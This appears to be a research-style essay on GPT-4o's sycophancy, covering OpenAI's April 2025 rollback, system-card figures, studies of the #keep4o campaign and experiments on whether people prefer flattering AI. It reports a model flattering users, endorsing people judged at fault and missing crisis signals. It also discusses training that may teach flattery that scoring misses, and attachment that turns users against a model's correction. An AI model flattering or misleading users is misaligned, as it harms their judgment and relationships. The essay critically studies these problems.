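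Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

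The users in the A/B tests liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. This may be because a compliment is pleasant once and grating by the twentieth time, or because people who post about AI models dislike flattery more than most. The episode counts against the claim that public pressure favours sycophancy, because here public pressure led OpenAI to remove the most openly flattering version of GPT-4o. But three days was probably too short for many people to become attached to HH, so we can't tell whether they would have defended it after a year.

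### Which GPT-4o did users defend?

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries say in the Times that it was a version from late March 2025, which staff called GG. The Times account is more likely to be right because it draws on people who worked at the company, agrees with the Wall Street Journal and gives a reason for the choice: GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

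The confusion may come from how OpenAI published its versions. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI put the March update in the API only as chatgpt-4o-latest. It said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model, but it never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. Anyone looking through the dated versions for the last one before April would have found November's.

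| Version | Released | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 2024 | Launch version; left the API in October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | August 2024 | Due to leave the API in January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | November 2024 | Last dated snapshot; due to leave the API in January 2027 |
| GG | Late March 2025 | Gave way to HH in April; OpenAI restored it from 28 April |
| HH | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew it from 28 April |

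GG had problems too. During the April backlash, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. Those updates include GG, the version OpenAI was about to restore. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other company leaders had also received a run of strange emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing secrets of the universe to them. Since GG came out only late that month, some of these emails may be about the version before it.

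OpenAI also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in ChatGPT. The company says such changes are easy to make but affect a model's responses less than new post-training does. So the model that users defended in August 2025 probably came from GG and kept much of its character, with instructions to flatter less. Without a dated snapshot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights again before retiring the model.

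From September 2025, OpenAI sometimes answered emotional messages with another model. Willison (2025) quotes Turley's explanation that the system chose a model for each message, switched only temporarily, and would name the active model if the user asked. A user who didn't ask could mistake a GPT-5 reply for one from GPT-4o. Descriptions of GPT-4o's manner from late 2025 onwards are therefore less reliable than earlier ones, especially for emotional conversations.

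Wu calculates that GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT 641 days after its launch. HH was available for about half a percent of that time. Much commentary still uses HH's behaviour as evidence of what GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep, although those defenders were asking for a version without HH's changes.

### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5

The best published figures on the sycophancy of the GPT-4o version that users defended come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests that the company published when it released GPT-5. The card compares the new models with "the most recent GPT-4o model", the version that ChatGPT's users were about to lose.

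In the offline test, OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced GPT-4o | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers | 0.040 |

GPT-4o's sycophancy score was nearly three times that of its replacement, gpt-5-main. OpenAI also sampled replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

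OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind the 75% fall, which could be a drop from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%. The offline score doesn't show how common sycophancy was in ordinary use either, because OpenAI chose test messages that were likely to elicit it. The figures are good evidence that the version of GPT-4o that campaigners defended was more sycophantic than GPT-5, but they don't show how often it flattered ordinary users.

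The comparison may also overstate GPT-5's advantage, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score similar to the test as a reward signal. A model trained this way can learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring system recognises and keep the kinds that it misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, raises the worry that training against obvious sycophancy may teach a model to flatter without users realising it, which would be more dangerous in the long run. The commentary accepts that subtler flattery would still be a large improvement on GPT-4o's in the short term. GPT-4o's score doesn't have this problem, since OpenAI introduced the training signal with GPT-5.

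When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some coverage went further than these figures. Silberling (2026) wrote in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it "remains OpenAI's highest scoring model for sycophancy". Silberling cites no source, and the claim can't be traced to any ranking by OpenAI. The closest match is the system card, where GPT-4o does have the highest sycophancy score, but among only three models. The card gives no sycophancy scores for GPT-4.1, o3 or the earlier GPT-4 models. It also gives none for HH, which presumably would have scored higher than the GPT-4o that OpenAI tested. The published evidence shows only that GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the GPT-5 models that replaced it.

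### Emotional reliance

OpenAI published less about whether GPT-4o encouraged emotional dependence. It first studied the subject in autumn 2024, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. But lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more, and the study didn't compare GPT-4o with another company's model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was unusual.

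In October 2025, OpenAI published a direct comparison of GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes cases as worrying when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed the models' responses to difficult conversations of this kind and found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 507. The reduction was 39% for conversations involving psychosis or mania and 52% for those involving self-harm or suicide. The experts agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing, so there was a good deal of room for personal judgment.

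OpenAI also announced larger improvements that don't involve GPT-4o. It estimated that the update had cut undesired responses about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, and that the share of acceptable responses in an automated test had risen from 50% to 97%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* confirms that both figures compare the October version of GPT-5 with the 15 August version. *ChatGPT*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, noted that OpenAI had switched comparison models without explanation.

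The August version of GPT-5, which users called cold, responded badly to 50% of the emotional reliance cases in OpenAI's test. OpenAI chose those cases to be hard, so the model's failure rate in everyday use was much lower. But a model that felt cold to GPT-4o's fans could still handle a dependent user badly. OpenAI had also claimed that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but its October figures can't confirm this because they don't compare the August GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

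OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the tests and had a legal interest in the results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbots, says that apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, little is clear about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. Some outside researchers have supported OpenAI's general picture. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* mentions a similar comparison by the City University of New York and King's College London, which found safety improvements in GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o. These studies mostly concern how a model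 treats someone in distress, and a model could do that well and still flatter other users.

### Had GPT-4o been more empathetic?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), the clinical study of three OpenAI models discussed in the first section, tried to test this directly.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The simulated users included a bereaved person, a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the AI, someone trying to start a romance with it, and a 17-year-old who self-harms. Each scenario had ten scripted user messages, which grew more intense, pushed for advice and tested attachment before the conversation settled. The Keemans ran every scenario five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with the same short system prompt asking the model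 to be warm, helpful and honest about its limitations. This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, taking the earlier conversation into account.

| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
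| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were the same, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The difference in empathy scores was not significant by that standard. GPT-5-mini was significantly better at crisis detection, or noticing that a user is in danger and responding properly. GPT-4o was significantly better at advice safety, or avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals.

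The average scores don't show the widest gaps between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. When the 17-year-old began to describe self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6, and it missed the danger in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In the retiree scenario, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. But GPT-4o did better on advice safety when a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, scoring 7.58 to GPT-5-mini's 6.46.

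The Keemans conclude that users mistook a change in the models' caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, and that people remember the best moments of a conversation instead of the average. This explanation is a guess, since the study involved no users. The variation was also largest in crisis detection, and o4-mini varied more than GPT-4o in empathy, yet nobody campaigned for o4-mini in the same way. The Keemans attribute this to few people having personal conversations with o4-mini, which is plausible but also untested.

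Their main result is weaker than it looks, because all three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10. When scores cluster that high, the scale can't distinguish a very warm model from a fairly warm one, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the models were equally empathetic. Still, in the mental health scenarios alone, GPT-4o scored slightly but significantly lower than the other two models, which counts against the protesters.

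The scoring is also open to doubt. The Keemans used EmpathyC, a product of Keido Labs, which the first author founded and which has an interest in showing that its product finds things users can't see. They disclose this and say they had expected GPT-4o to score higher, so they weren't looking for the result they got. But nobody has yet checked EmpathyC's scores against those of human clinicians. None of the six dimensions measures sycophancy, and the definition of empathy includes validating the user, so a sycophantic reply might earn a good empathy score for the same qualities that make it sycophantic.

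GPT-5-mini was also the wrong model to compare with GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card lists gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor. That model replaced GPT-4o for most users, and it was the one most protesters were complaining about, but the study never tested it. The API's GPT-5-mini appears to be the successor to o4-mini, which the Keemans tested only because a configuration error substituted it for GPT-4o. They kept the results when they found the mistake.

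The Keemans also didn't test the version of GPT-4o that the protesters missed. They used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot about seven months older than GG. OpenAI had updated the model's personality in between, and ChatGPT also used a different system prompt and, for many users, memory. The high advice safety score therefore applies to a version that few of the protesters had in mind. It may even suggest that GPT-4o became more sycophantic between August 2024 and March 2025, though nobody has published the same test on both versions. Outside researchers can't run the test on the later version because OpenAI has removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API.

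## What reasons did GPT-4o's defenders give?

The version of GPT-4o that users defended was more sycophantic than the model that replaced it, but flattery may not be why they defended it. Thousands of them posted publicly about why they wanted it back, and three researchers have sorted collections of these posts by content.

### The first two days

The 150 posts in Naito's sample date from 8 and 9 August 2025, just after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube comments. Seventy-four were in Japanese and 76 in English.

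Each post went into one of six categories: emotional attachment, criticism of how the company behaved, effects on daily life, insults, comparisons of performance, and other. A post counted as attachment if the user wrote about the model as a person, for instance as the only friend who understood them. Attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%), an odds ratio of 5.88. Only six posts in either language compared the models' performance.

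Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to understand themselves through their relationships and so described a loss, while English speakers were more inclined to protest or joke. The sample doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a difference in who uses ChatGPT for company in each country.

The coding also leaned towards attachment, because ambiguous posts went to whichever category had the stronger emotional tone. Naito coded the posts alongside GPT-5 and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the two disagreed on 27 posts, so their raw agreement was 82%, and kappa should be lower than that. If both coders used the categories about as often as the final counts suggest, kappa was about 0.70, which is still reasonable agreement. Coding errors of this size could not explain the whole gap between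 the languages unless they ran in opposite directions in the two languages.

### Nine days of #Keep4o

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied a larger sample of all 1,482 English posts that X returned for the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, from 381 accounts. Two coders read every post and marked which of ten codes applied. About 27% of posts expressed relational attachment, 13% instrumental dependency (reliance on the model for work or other tasks) and 6.3% both.

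The posts about attachment often treated GPT-4o as an individual. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said goodbye to the model, or wrote that it had calmed them when they were depressed. The posts about dependency described working methods that users had spent months building around the model's quirks. One user who ran a creative business called GPT-4o a partner and said its sudden removal hurt the business. Some posts mixed the two complaints, as when a user who found GPT-5 unpleasant to work with said they didn't care whether it was smarter.

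Fifty-nine percent of the posts received none of the ten codes. A post that just demands the model back gives no reason, so the percentages cover only what some protesters chose to mention, and we can't infer the others' motives from their silence.

The 13% counted as instrumental dependency consists largely of users who said the model made them feel valued, validated or understood. In Lai's table, only 55 posts mentioned productivity or automating tasks, so most of the rest must come from a code called "Personal Relevance", which has 143 posts and covers those feelings.

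### Losing the choice

Losing a favourite model explains why people were upset, but Lai doubted that it explained why they organised. Lai proposed that they did so because OpenAI had taken away their choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. When someone openly restricts people's freedom, they tend to push back to restore it, which psychologists call reactance.

To test this, Lai used lists of phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and to detect two kinds of protest. Rights-based protest used words such as "rights", "consent" and "democracy", while relational protest used words such as "grief", "friend" and "soul".

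| Score for lost choice | Example phrases | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none, or "suddenly changed" | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | "can't choose", "no option" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 | "forced", "yanked away" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned a loss of choice at all were 1.85 times as likely as the others to contain rights-based protest (27.7% against 14.9%, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts scoring 2 or 3, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). For relational protest at the same threshold, it was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), which is compatible with no difference. Lai concludes that losing the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights.

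This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile. The whole effect comes from the 31 posts with the highest score, 16 of which used the language of rights. Posts that explicitly said users could no longer choose were no more likely to use that language than posts that didn't. The phrase lists may also overlap, since "removed without consent" is an example of the highest score and "consent" is an example of rights-based protest. Even without that overlap, saying that a company forced you to do something is already close to complaining about rights.

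The confidence intervals assume that posts are independent, but the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. The intervals are therefore too narrow.

The phrase lists also picked up only about a tenth of the posts in which the two human coders saw lost choice. The published accuracy figures imply that the coders saw some loss of choice in roughly 670 posts, or 45% of the sample. That is more than the share expressing attachment, although it includes posts that only complained about a sudden change. Lost choice was therefore a bigger theme of the protest than the phrase counts suggest. Around 600 posts in the comparison group mentioned it in other words, so the ratios are weak evidence of how strongly the two ideas are linked.

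Sam Altman accepted part of the complaint at the time. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes his statement that suddenly withdrawing models that users depended on in their work "was a mistake". But the loss of choice can't fully explain the campaign for GPT-4o, because users lost GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day in February 2026 without a campaign of similar size. People seem to have objected to losing the choice because they cared about GPT-4o in particular.

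### Eight months of posts

Wu followed the campaign for much longer, from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to code them according to written definitions. The model classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyse and identified an explicit reason for defending GPT-4o in 22,879 of those, about 40%.

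Each post could have up to two reasons, and 63% of the posts with any reason had two, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column compares one person's labels for 200 posts with the majority label from five language models.

| Reason | Posts | Share of posts with a reason | Kappa, person and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 8,403 | 36.7% | 0.62 |
| Interaction style and response quality | 7,002 | 30.6% | 0.58 |
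| User rights and legitimacy | 6,691 | 29.3% | 0.59 |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | 6,448 | 28.2% | 0.80 |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% | 0.73 |
| Personalised support and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% | 0.52 |
| Other | 365 | 1.6% | 0.50 |

Trust covers emotional support, a sense of safety and companionship. Interaction style covers warmth, humour, empathy, tone and understanding of context. Both appear in 2,944 posts, and at least one appears in 12,461, or 54% of the posts that gave a reason. The other 46% argued instead that OpenAI had treated its customers unfairly, that GPT-4o had no adequate substitute, or that society has an interest in keeping such models.

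That 46% may include users who felt a bond with the model, since people can lead with a principle because it sounds better than an attachment. But users' rights appeared as the only reason more often than other arguments did. About a third of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason, compared with a tenth of those that cited interaction style.

The defenders' demands were broader than their reasons might suggest. Of 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, 42% asked for continued access, and 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved. These changes included switching users to another model in emotional conversations and adding safeguards meant to limit attachment.

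Wu describes the check on the coding as preliminary. It covers only the reasons, and it tests the majority vote of five models, not GPT-4o mini alone. Agreement was weakest on personalised support and interaction style, where the coder has to distinguish liking the model's manner from feeling a bond with it. That distinction is important to this question, so the gap between 36.7% and 30.6% shouldn't carry much weight.

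An earlier analysis also suggests how much the results depend on the coding. In May 2026, three months before Wu's paper, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file addressed to OpenAI. It cites an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts from the same eight months, almost certainly the same collection. In that analysis, 4,951 posts, or 36% of those that gave a reason, cited a trusted relationship, which implies that about 14,000 posts gave a reason. Wu later counted about 23,000. The share citing a trusted relationship barely changed, but the share saying that replacements had failed rose from 18% to 28%. The matching collections also suggest that Wu and the campaign had some contact, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the coding.

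### Whose reasons these are

Even the largest of these collections, Wu's 6,270 accounts, covers only about 6% of GPT-4o's daily users on the lowest estimate of 100,000. The account holders also selected themselves, by deciding to post and by using a campaign's hashtag. Someone who preferred GPT-4o for drafting emails but didn't much mind losing it is unlikely to be among them.

Many posts were also attempts to persuade. In Lai's sample, 231 of the 598 replies addressed Altman and another 60 addressed OpenAI, so about half were directed at the people who could bring the model back. Users making such an appeal will pick the argument most likely to work, and some may have asked GPT-4o to help write it. Naito excluded posts that looked AI-generated, while Lai kept posts from automated accounts as part of the public conversation.

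The movement's own archives are even more selective. The 4o Resonance Library's *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?* presents 722 testimonials about changes such as finishing a doctorate or overcoming anxiety, and introduces them as transformations that came "Not through dependency". The archive exists partly to support the campaign, so people who had a bad experience with GPT-4o had no reason to contribute.

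*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) gives some idea of how typical the campaigners were, because it doesn't rely on the hashtag. It covers 668,063 Reddit posts from 20 forums about AI models between October 2022 and December 2025. The study found a backlash when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and a recovery when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Hostility to OpenAI was already growing, with negative posts rising from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so GPT-4o's removal can't account for all of it. Still, the discontent reached beyond the campaign, and a better replacement seems to have eased it. The campaign's posts, however, didn't peak until February 2026, according to Wu. This pattern would make sense if most users wanted a good model and a smaller group wanted GPT-4o in particular.

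### Did anyone look for flattery?

None of the three studies had a category for sycophancy or praise. Wu would probably have classified a post saying that GPT-4o had admired the user's poems as interaction style, and Naito as attachment, in both cases grouping it with posts from people who liked the model's jokes. Wu's definitions mention sycophancy only under a demand to stop stigmatising users, where "victims of sycophancy" is one of the labels that users reject.

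Lai's "Personal Relevance" category came closest to measuring flattery, because it includes feeling validated. The two coders often disagreed about when it applied. The first used it for 143 posts and the second for about 64, but they agreed on only about 40 (kappa 0.35). Lai says that the published counts include only posts on which both coders agreed, but the published 143 is the first coder's total. If we count only the agreed posts, 2.7% of the sample mentioned feeling valued, validated or understood, instead of 9.6%. Either figure is a poor measure of flattery, since a model can make someone feel understood by actually understanding what they wrote.

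Even with a better codebook, stated reasons could show that other motives were present but couldn't rule out flattery as a motive. Few people write publicly that they want a machine to flatter them, and those being flattered may sincerely believe that the model has recognised their talent.

Some users did ask for sycophancy, at least in private. Windows Central quotes Altman telling the interviewer Cleo Abram that he was glad ChatGPT had become "less of a yes man", but that users had asked for the old style back. He quoted one as saying, "I've never had anyone in my life be supportive of me." According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, he added that some users said the old style had encouraged them to change their lives. They told him they could see why it was bad for other people's mental health, but it had been great for their own. This is the most direct evidence that defenders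 valued the trait OpenAI was removing, but it is second-hand, from an executive explaining why his company's new model was unpopular, and he didn't say how many users had told him this.

### Two readings of the same posts

On one reading, GPT-4o's defenders supported it because it validated them. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. Naito describes how this could happen. Once users think of a model as a companion, they experience a safety update as someone taking the companion away, so the company has only a short period in which it can easily correct the model. The demands in Wu's data to remove safeguards against attachment fit this account, as does GPT-4o's poor sycophancy score. If the model told people for a year that their ideas were brilliant,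 that praise partly explains their high opinion of its judgment.

This reading can easily be made to fit any evidence. If users report no benefit, they have gained nothing from the model, and if they report a great benefit, that shows how strongly the model has captured them. The reading is useful only if it comes with a way to recognize a defender who hasn't been captured.

On the other reading, the defenders lost something of real value, and calling them deluded adds insult to the loss. Wu found 3,563 posts that objected to this treatment, about 13% of the posts that made a demand. Some of the benefits users describe are specific and have little to do with praise. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected valid answers from 645 people in December 2025. Of the 78 autistic users who answered questions about autism, 87% said GPT-4o let them communicate naturally, without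 having to "translate" themselves for other people. Among users with a disability or health condition, 90% had tried to replace GPT-4o for related needs, and 95% of those who tried had found nothing adequate.

The survey is weak evidence of how much GPT-4o helped. Both authors disclose that they belong to the campaign, and they recruited respondents through its hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Respondents knew that their answers would support advocacy. In one sitting, they rated from memory their wellbeing before, during and after stable access to GPT-4o.

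People with a condition said that GPT-4o had raised their wellbeing by 4.1 points on a ten-point scale, and that they had lost 4.1 points since August 2025. These were current users who still had GPT-4o for most conversations, so they may have overstated the loss to make their case. But the loss may have been real, because OpenAI was switching models in the conversations that mattered most to them. Among current users, 92% said this had happened when they shared personal experiences or feelings.

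The authors also mistakenly compare the size of the benefit to that of antidepressants. Their figure of 8.4% to 12.1% is the share of variation in reported improvement associated with relying heavily on GPT-4o and, at the upper end, also with hours of use, age, gender and location. It isn't based on a comparison of users with non-users, so it can't estimate the model's effect.

The two readings are less opposed than their supporters' argument suggests. The people Altman described knew that the model was a yes-man and wanted it anyway, because nobody else had ever encouraged them. That encouragement wasn't sycophancy if it did them good without misleading them, but it was if it led them to leave a job because of a bad idea. Asking users why they liked the model can't establish which happened.

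Altman's position falls between the two readings. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI didn't want to encourage delusion in users who struggle to tell reality from fiction, but otherwise planned to "treat adult users like adults". He worried more about subtle cases than extreme ones. A user whom flattery has slightly misled about their own abilities would be a very subtle case.

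### What would tell them apart

A blind comparison would be a useful test, though only OpenAI can run it on GPT-4o itself. Defenders would submit their own questions and receive two unlabeled answers, one from GPT-4o and one from a version trained to be just as warm but to point out mistakes. If they preferred the second version or couldn't tell the two apart, flattery was not what they would miss. If they consistently chose GPT-4o, that would support the first reading, particularly if they changed their minds after seeing which mistakes it had failed to point out.

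OpenAI knows which subscribers kept returning to the submenu for GPT-4o and which had the option but moved on, so it could also score both groups' earlier conversations for sycophancy. If those who stayed had received no more flattery than those who left, it would be hard to argue that flattery had kept them. A difference would be harder to interpret, because people who want praise ask for it, and a model that tends to agree will supply it.

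Neither test would show whether the model was good for people. To find out, someone would have had to measure users' wellbeing, work and relationships before the retirement in February 2026 and again some months later, preferably with reports from people who know them. If the first reading is right, most defenders should recover, and many should come to think they are better off. If the second is right, the losses should last and be visible to other people. Duchesne and Xu sent a follow-up survey to disabled users who relied on GPT-4o, but the answers they analysed arrived before 6 February, a week before the model was retired.

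## Do people prefer AI that flatters them?

Experiments can test how much people like being flattered, but campaign posts can't show this about their writers. The experiments randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid model and compare how they respond. The results vary with what the model flatters people about, how openly it does so and how long they use it.

### What raters reward

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, so early research looked for a preference for flattery in those choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from a dataset Anthropic had published. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen. Agreeing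 with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful replies.

A second test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd-workers without internet access compared a reply that agreed persuasively with the mistake and a reply that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. Because the workers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, their errors show that a persuasive falsehood can fool raters, not that people enjoy hearing that they are right.

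Developers train a preference model to predict people's choices, then use its scores as a reward signal instead of asking people to judge every reply during training. The preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure may be largely due to length, since a bare correction gives the user little to work with. The 45% figure is more worrying, because the truthful reply was also helpful.

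Ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. When they used the preference model to pick the best of many replies, some forms of sycophancy became less common.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human choices, including the Anthropic data, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, so part of the apparent preference for flattery was a preference for replies that agreed with users who were right.

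### Advice about a quarrel

People have more at stake when they ask about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

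They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read one reply. The reply either supported what they had done or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed their actions and the other disapproved. The table gives the change that sycophancy produced, on a scale from 1 to 7:

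| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

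All these differences were statistically significant. People preferred the replies that made them more certain of themselves and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic reply.

The preference was consistent but modest. The 0.61 increase in willingness to return is about 0.3 standard deviations, estimated from its confidence interval. If we picked one person at random from each live chat group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic model would be more willing to return about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy made no difference.

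The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism as well as their liking for flattery. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so the disapproving model may sometimes have been unfair, and a participant could have had good reason to trust it less.

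In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-sounding style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how people rated the reply or whether they would return. If this held generally, agreement rather than warmth would win people over. But each participant read only one reply, while many of the people who missed GPT-4o's manner had used it for months.

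### When flattery puts people off

Users complained loudly when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Some experiments have also found that sycophancy reduces users' trust in a model. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), some of the 100 participants used a model that agreed with their factual mistakes. They acted as though they trusted the model only 58% of the time, and their stated trust in it fell during the experiment. Stated trust rose among those who used an ordinary model.

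Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated two things that a sycophantic model does: it praises the user, and it adopts the user's opinion. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and it either came round to their opinion or went on presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

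| | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less sincere and less trustworthy when it came with praise, and more so when it didn't. In the group that received both praise and agreement, 26 people (nearly half, if the four groups were equal in size) complained in their comments that the chatbot was too agreeable, and one compared it to a yes-man. A man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone wrote that it did so because he was making good points.

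This result is fragile, and a larger study could easily find something different. The combined effect is small and only just significant (p = 0.033). Going by the published standard errors, neither row of the table would show a significant difference on its own. Participants also barely noticed the praise, rating the chatbot that praised them 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81.

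Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. Sycophancy increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral, though this difference was also only just significant. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly influenced by its approval.

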